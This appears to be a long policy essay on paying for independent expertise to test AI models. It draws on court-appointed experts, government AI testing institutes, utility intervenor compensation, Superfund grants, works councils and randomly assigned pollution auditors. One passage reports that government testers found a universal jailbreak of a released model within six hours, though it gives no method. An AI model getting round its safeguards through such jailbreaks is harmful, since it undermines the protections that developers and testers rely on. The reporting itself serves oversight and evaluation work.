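Judges sometimes disagree with their own advisers. In Oregon, the court's epidemiologist thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had generally used accepted methods, but Judge Jones still excluded their testimony as unreliable on other grounds. A judge can disagree more easily when an adviser's report shows each step of the reasoning. In the hypothetical case, anyone with a calculator could check the answer to the first question.

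The right to cross-examine protects the weaker side only if that side knows what to ask. Fifteen judges told Cecil and Willging that lawyers had cross-examined the court's expert, and none of the judges suggested that the questions had troubled the expert. Without its own technical help, the water company might never have asked about forgotten passwords.

### Hidden disagreement and delay

A single neutral expert can make unsettled science look settled. There is no scientific consensus on safety thresholds, so two equally honest experts might reach opposite conclusions, and the court would hear only the one it appointed. *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* argues that special experts and panels are a formulaic solution that overlooks the particular circumstances in which people produce scientific evidence. For an AI test, those circumstances include who chose the tasks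 and how much effort went into eliciting the model's capabilities.

A panel helps only if its members can check one another. The breast implant panel had four members, each from a different field, so no second epidemiologist reviewed the epidemiology. One member would have preferred two experts from each discipline, though Hooper and colleagues thought this might double the cost. In an AI case, a court could sensibly appoint two experts on the most disputed question, probably elicitation, and one on each of the others.

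Courts should routinely ask Pointer's question about legitimate disagreement, since it takes almost no effort. Experts should also be free to publish dissents, as the security tester did in the hypothetical case. The court could then have the panel and the parties' experts discuss their remaining differences together, as in concurrent evidence. But more opinions aren't always useful, and Willging cites a ruling that a judge may refuse to appoint an expert who would only add to the disagreement.

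Delay is a more serious problem for AI than it was for breast implants, because a developer may have replaced the model before the experts report. Most members of the implant panel thought firmer deadlines would have let them finish in a year, and one suggested keeping lists of prescreened experts. Such a list could save months of searching in an AI case, but someone would have to update it often because AI researchers change jobs frequently.

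A permanent "science court" would go further by having scientific judges hear technical disputes and report to the ordinary courts. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* reports the objection that this would give too few people too much power. It prefers temporary panels with rotating members, like those that review research grants. Rotation would also keep AI developers from learning which few people they needed to please.

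Judges can save time by asking about expert evidence at the first conference in a case. In Cecil and Willging's interviews, most judges who had appointed an expert just before or during a trial wished they had done it earlier. But a judge cannot appoint an expert until someone sues, and by then the model has usually been released or has already caused harm.

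## Public money for independent expertise

A government, unlike a court, can pay for expertise before a developer releases a model. It can set up a public body that tests models itself, or it can fund counter-expertise, which is independent technical analysis that lets a weaker party test a stronger party's evidence. Governments have been trying public testing bodies for AI since 2023. Counter-expertise has a longer record in electricity pricing, toxic-waste clean-ups and workplace technology, and both its successes and its failures there are useful to know about.

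### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of national supercomputers. It also recruited senior people from AI companies, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind. But it has no legal right to see a model. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, often shortly before a release, and it tests what they provide. It publishes a free testing program called Inspect and some of its results, but withholds details that would help an attacker or that a developer supplied in confidence.

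The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) works similarly on a smaller scale. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major models before and after release. CAISI has also published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which it could test without permission because their weights are open.

The EU's AI Office has far more legal power but relies more on outsiders for technical work. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also sought 60 experts for the scientific panel, which advises the office but is not a laboratory. Panel members must be independent of AI developers.

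| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | The Commission can demand it |
| Who does the testing | Mostly its own staff | Its own staff, sometimes with the UK institute | Its own staff, contractors and appointed experts |
| Compute | National supercomputers, but the developer's servers for closed models | Its own servers for open models, the developer's for closed ones | Partly through contractors, with the developer's servers for closed models |
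| What it publishes | Selected results, methods and software | Selected results and guidelines | Mainly guidance, since most evidence about a particular model is confidential |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers don't need its approval first |

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the limits of voluntary testing. The UK institute had found it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep ordinary users from using those abilities, but the institute's specialists found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak, but the institute couldn't properly test that version.

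Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) accepted that the model might be perfectly safe, but argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repair worked and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute anyway. The government had found a serious fault but could not insist on checking the repair. A narrow rule would close that gap without a full licensing system by requiring a developer whose safeguard fails a government test to give the testers time with the repaired version before release.

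Developers also choose which governments can access their models. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to American organisations and the UK institute, and Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies elsewhere felt this put them at a disadvantage. Even the US government's cybersecurity agency reportedly lacked access.

### Paying critics in utility cases

When an American electricity company wants to raise its prices, a state commission decides the matter in hearings that resemble a trial. The company brings lawyers and consultants and can recover their fees through customers' bills. To make this less one-sided, thirteen states have intervenor compensation, which pays for lawyers and experts on the customers' side. *Powering Participation* (Westbrook, Ung-Kono and colleagues, 2026) compares these schemes. Two of its authors work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which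 helps communities take part in such hearings and therefore has an interest in the schemes' success.

California's program is the largest. It is open to customers, and groups representing them, if the cost of taking part would be a significant hardship. A group must give notice near the start of a case, take part at its own expense, and submit a claim within 60 days of the decision. An administrative law judge then reviews whether the group's work made a "substantial contribution" and whether its hours and rates were reasonable. The company usually pays the award and adds it to customers' bills. There is no cap on what a group can earn.

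Between 2008 and 2012 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) awarded $25.5 million for 337 claims, or about $76,000 each, according to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013). In one case the commission paid a group $784,000 and estimated that the group's work had saved customers $354 million. The auditor concluded that the scheme brought a wide range of interests into the hearings and that the commission scrutinised claims thoroughly. Claimants don't always receive the full amount they claim. CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Center for Accessible Technology* (2023), a proposed decision on telephone services for prisoners, awarded the group $113,362 of the $125,174 it claimed.

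The worst problem is delay. State law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim, but the California State Auditor found that the commission met this deadline only 6% of the time. It still had a backlog in August 2026, when CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) listed as pending a $91,724.58 claim that the Center for Biological Diversity had filed almost 22 months earlier. One frequent participant told Westbrook and colleagues that it waits an average of 30 months from the opening of a case to payment. Some groups borrow at 9 or 10% in the meantime. A group that borrowed $100,000 at 10% for 30 months would owe about $25,000 in simple interest, and the interest the commission adds to late awards covers only a fraction of that.

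Ten groups received 84% of the money in the five years the auditor reviewed, probably because only organisations that can afford to wait for payment take part regularly. Payments are even more concentrated in a separate California scheme for insurance prices, where Araullo's *Consumer Watchdog received 97% of California intervenor fees in 2025, data shows* puts that group's share at $1.43 million. The state's insurance commissioner wants to spread the money more widely, and has passed on complaints that a few regular participants dominate the process and that it can cause delays and extra costs. Consumer Watchdog answered that its 2025 payments covered work going back to 2021, including 14 cases in which the commissioner had held up payment, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026). The complaints about dominance and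 late payment may both be fair, because slow payment drives away the newcomers who would make the field less concentrated.

Paying only for success can also leave useful criticism unpaid. In 2011 AT&T dropped its plan to buy T-Mobile before California's commission had ruled on it. The commission still paid the groups that had opposed the merger, and AT&T sued. The state's Court of Appeal held that a group can earn compensation without a final decision, but only for successful work reflected in an order or ruling. Under a similar rule for AI, a critic could go unpaid if the developer responded by quietly fixing the flaw or abandoning the model.

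Michigan avoids some of these problems by awarding grants in advance. Energy companies pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, and a five-member board awards about $2.1 million a year. The board is independent of the commission, and its members can't have recent financial ties to the companies or belong to a group seeking a grant. Grantees get up to 85% of their budget as they spend it and the rest after the board approves their final report.

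In one Michigan case, the company asked to raise household prices by 13.9% and got 6.38% after two grantees argued against the increase. The board's savings estimates are less reliable than they look, because the board credits the same $124 million from another case to both groups that took part in it. The state attorney general also receives money from the fund to argue for customers, which makes it even harder to tell what a particular grant achieved.

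Both states' schemes depend on a formal proceeding in which a decision-maker has to consider the critic's evidence before the company can act. AI safety mostly lacks such proceedings. No American authority has to approve a new model, so a funded critic would have no proceeding to intervene in. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement could create one if it let outsiders submit evidence and question the developer's experts. Without such a proceeding, public money can still pay for a good critique, but the developer can ignore it.

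### Grants for communities near toxic waste

Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up the country's most dangerous waste sites. Since 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered local groups money to hire a technical adviser who can explain the agency's studies and clean-up plans. Unlike an intervenor, a community is supposed to get its grant before the important decisions are made.

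eCFR's *Grants for Technical Assistance* (2000), still in force in July 2026, caps the initial grant at $50,000 and allows one grant per polluted site at a time. The recipient must be a non-profit group representing people the site may affect, and must contribute 20% of the project's cost in money or volunteer time unless the EPA waives this. It can't take money from a company that may be responsible for the pollution. Universities and groups affiliated with national organisations are ineligible.

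*EPA's Superfund TAG Program* (Hembra, 1992) reports that Congress's audit agency contacted ten grant recipients and found nine satisfied with their advisers. But only 103 communities had received a grant, about 9% of those that might have qualified. Applying took nine months on average and hiring an adviser took another six, while decisions about the site went ahead. Many AI models would be out of date before outsiders facing the same 15-month delay could hire an adviser.

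Paperwork was partly to blame. One recipient had filled a room of her house and part of her garage with the records she had to keep. Conflicts of interest, which are also a problem in AI evaluation, were harder to fix. A small community in Colorado called more than 100 potential advisers and received one bid, because the others had worked for the EPA or the polluter or wanted to keep that option open.

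The effort officials made also affected how many communities got grants. In the EPA region with seven people working on the scheme, 35% of potentially eligible communities had grants, compared with 2% in the region with no dedicated staff. *Agency Management of The Superfund Technical Assistance Grant (TAG) Program* (1996), an audit by the EPA's inspector general, found that the agency had awarded only $8.2 million of the $33 million it had budgeted since 1988. The agency also had no adequate measure of whether the scheme was working.

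The most important restriction is that a group can't spend the grant on collecting new data, such as soil samples, or on a lawsuit, an expert witness or a challenge to a final EPA decision. Some recipients told Congress's auditors that they should be able to pay for new samples when their adviser doubted the official ones. The EPA replied that the money was for understanding and taking part in the clean-up, and that communities had other ways to pursue disputes. Under the same rules, a group worried about an AI model could pay a specialist to read the system card but not to test the model.

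### Experts for works councils

In Germany and France, elected employee representatives can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Section 80 of Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) lets a works council do this when it needs an expert to do its job. Employers used to dispute whether the need was real. Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* explains that a 2021 reform settled this for AI, because the law now treats an expert as necessary whenever the council's duties require it to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer still have to agree on the person, the task and the fee, and a labour court can decide if they can't.

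The expert can also work from the employer's documents. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers that they must give the council all necessary documents about an AI tool throughout the project, and that a court can enforce this. Employers take this right into account in their planning. The CHRO Association, which represents human-resources executives, recommends a company-wide master agreement on AI so that managers don't have to bargain over each tool separately.

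In France, the employees' committee in a company with at least 50 staff can call in an accredited expert when the employer introduces new technology. The employer normally pays 80% of the fee and the committee pays the rest. The employer has ten days to ask a court to review the need for an expert, the choice of expert, the scope of the work or the price. Committees can also get more time through the courts. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend AI tools it was already piloting until it had finished consulting its committee. The UK and US testing institutes have no comparable power over a developer.

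These rights apply to the employer, which is usually a customer of the AI developer. An expert can examine how an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, but the employer may know little about how the developer tested the model. An employer could fix this by buying the model only if the developer agrees to cooperate with such experts.

The other weakness in Germany is that few workplaces have a works council. The bill for the 2021 reform, the Bundestag's *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*, cites a 2019 survey that found councils in only 9% of eligible workplaces in the west and 10% in the east. These tend to be larger workplaces, so the councils covered about 41% of employees in the west. The Bundesrat (2025), which represents Germany's states, called the reform only a first step.

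| | Utility cases, California | Utility cases, Michigan | Superfund grants | Works-council experts, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Customers and their representatives, if the cost is a hardship | Non-profits and local governments acting for household customers | One local non-profit per site | Any works council assessing AI |
| Who decides | The commission that hears the case | An independent board | The EPA, whose plans the adviser reviews | Employer and council, or a court |
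| Who pays | The company, then its customers | Energy companies, then their customers | Taxpayers, with a 20% local share | The employer |
| When the money comes | Often years later | During the case | Mostly as reimbursement | As the expert bills |
| Main weakness | Only groups that can wait take part | The fund runs out every year | No money for new data | Most workplaces have no council |

### Public computers and closed models

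Some governments offer researchers computing power instead of money. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers time on government and donated machines. In the UK, researchers can apply to use the supercomputers Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,400 specialised chips and opened fully in July 2025. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

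California's public computing cluster, CalCompute, is only a plan so far. SB 53 provides for a group of experts to design it and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, but only if the legislature funds that work.

Researchers cannot run a closed frontier model on any of these machines, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. They can use public machines to study open-weight models, develop white-box methods, train the probes that detect lies, or analyse transcripts a developer has already released. To query a closed model, they need an account with the developer. The American pilot partly got around this with donations from the companies, including up to $1 million in credits that OpenAI offered for work on subjects such as safety and evaluation. These donations helped researchers but left them dependent on the companies they were studying.

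A government could buy model usage at the normal price and let an independent panel distribute it. At $5 each, 30,000 tests would cost $150,000, a small expense for a public research programme. The contract would need to include a safe harbour for researchers and list the functions they get.

### Taking part without control

A scheme can pay for outsiders to take part and still leave every important decision to someone else. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied this problem in twelve African evaluation projects and three joint testing exercises by an international network of government institutes. They distinguished "design authority", which means deciding what to test and how to score it, from "infrastructure authority", which means controlling the models, compute, data and money that the test needs. People often confuse the two.

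Kenya's government institute took part in two of the exercises. In the first, its staff annotated and analysed answers in Kiswahili, while Singapore ran all the tests in ten languages on its own platform. In the second, which tested AI agents, Kenya also contributed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Both reports list its staff as co-authors. But the lead institutes ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools, and no public document gives Kenya a right to rerun the tests or reuse the materials.

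The automatic scoring in the second exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The people best placed to notice the mistakes had the least control over the scoring tools. This may have affected the results, although Adan and colleagues can't show that it caused the mistakes.

Money alone doesn't explain the pattern. Canada, a rich country, also has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, while Australia ran its own tests in two. In a Barcelona-led study of AI for reading pregnancy scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied images, but no African institution designed the study or did the analysis. The whole study ran on one consumer-grade graphics card, so a shortage of compute can't have kept the hospitals out of that work.

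Of the ten African projects that ran evaluations, only two reached what Adan and colleagues call high independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, paid for its computing with a foundation grant. SAfriSenti, in South Africa, used university hardware and rented cloud machines, and relied on volunteers to label its data. Both controlled the design as well as the resources. By contrast, IrokoBench, a benchmark of African languages, depended on five short-term sources of computing, each requiring a separate application. No project had access to a proprietary model's internals or to a proprietary model before its release.

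Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly build in the link between controlling resources and being independent, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also worked from public documents, which may leave out arrangements that favoured Kenya, and they can't tell whether Canada chose its role. Projects with full control over design but not over resources never got beyond partial independence, which is a more informative result.

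Their remedies are specific enough to write into a funding agreement. Each participant should lead the work on at least one type of harm, including its scoring, and should have its own access to the models and compute, on written terms that last several years. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep using the tests they helped to build. A funder could apply the same conditions to a small university or campaign group in a rich country.

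### Objections, and who should assign the auditor

Public money can replace dependence on a developer with dependence on the government. In the UK, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and announced that it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech, so a group worried about biased models lost a possible ally. In the US, Transformer reported that Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had been due to lead CAISI until the Commerce Department reversed the decision during his onboarding. Politics can also influence payments to critics. Participants in Wisconsin's utility cases told Westbrook and colleagues that whether environmental groups counted as representing the public interest had varied with the commissioners' political leanings.

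An endowment would give critics some protection from this. Indiana's fund for utility critics started in 1997 with $3 million from a legal settlement, has grown with later settlements and spends roughly what it earns on its investments. If California's lawsuit against OpenAI ends in a settlement, the state could use part of the money in the same way. A new fund should be more formal and open than Indiana's, whose board handles applications informally by phone and email and publishes very little about its awards.

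Developers can capture a public institute without breaking any rule. An institute that relies on voluntary access has reason to avoid annoying the companies, and its staff may want to work for them. A legal right of access deals with the first problem, and better pay and cooling-off periods help with the second. Funded critics can also become dependent on their funder. Some California groups earned 90 to 100% of their income from awards from the commission they argued before, so an independent board like Michigan's is a better funder.

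Officials also worry about paying twice for the same work. California cuts an award when a group repeats what the state's own consumer advocate has argued. That rule is sensible for arguments but would be a mistake for measurements, because repeating a disputed test is one of the best ways to find an error. An AI fund should pay for a second team to rerun the test behind an important result, but not for briefs that repeat points others have already made.

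A levy on developers, with a public body choosing the auditor, would address several of these objections. Each developer would pay in proportion to its revenue, as Michigan's energy companies do. The body would assign an auditor from an approved list and pay a fixed fee regardless of what the auditor found. New York's RAISE Act already requires large developers to pay for the state office that oversees them, though not for auditors. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's revenue, annualized from July–September, would raise about $67 million a year, or eight times METR's 2025 budget.

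Good evidence for this design comes from pollution auditing. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. The researchers made all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

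The rechecks would be the hardest part to copy. An inspector can measure a chimney again with the same instrument, but an AI evaluator's score depends on the prompts and scoring rules. The body could partly address this by requiring auditors to keep their prompts, scoring rules and transcripts, and by giving a second team the same checkpoint. It would also have very few auditors at first. If only three teams can test a model for biological risks and two of them have recently worked for its developer, only one is left to choose, so random assignment achieves nothing.

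A levy could pay to train more auditors, and the body that assigns them could reserve part of the money for critics who want to challenge an auditor's report. But the body would also need a legal right to send its auditors into AI companies.
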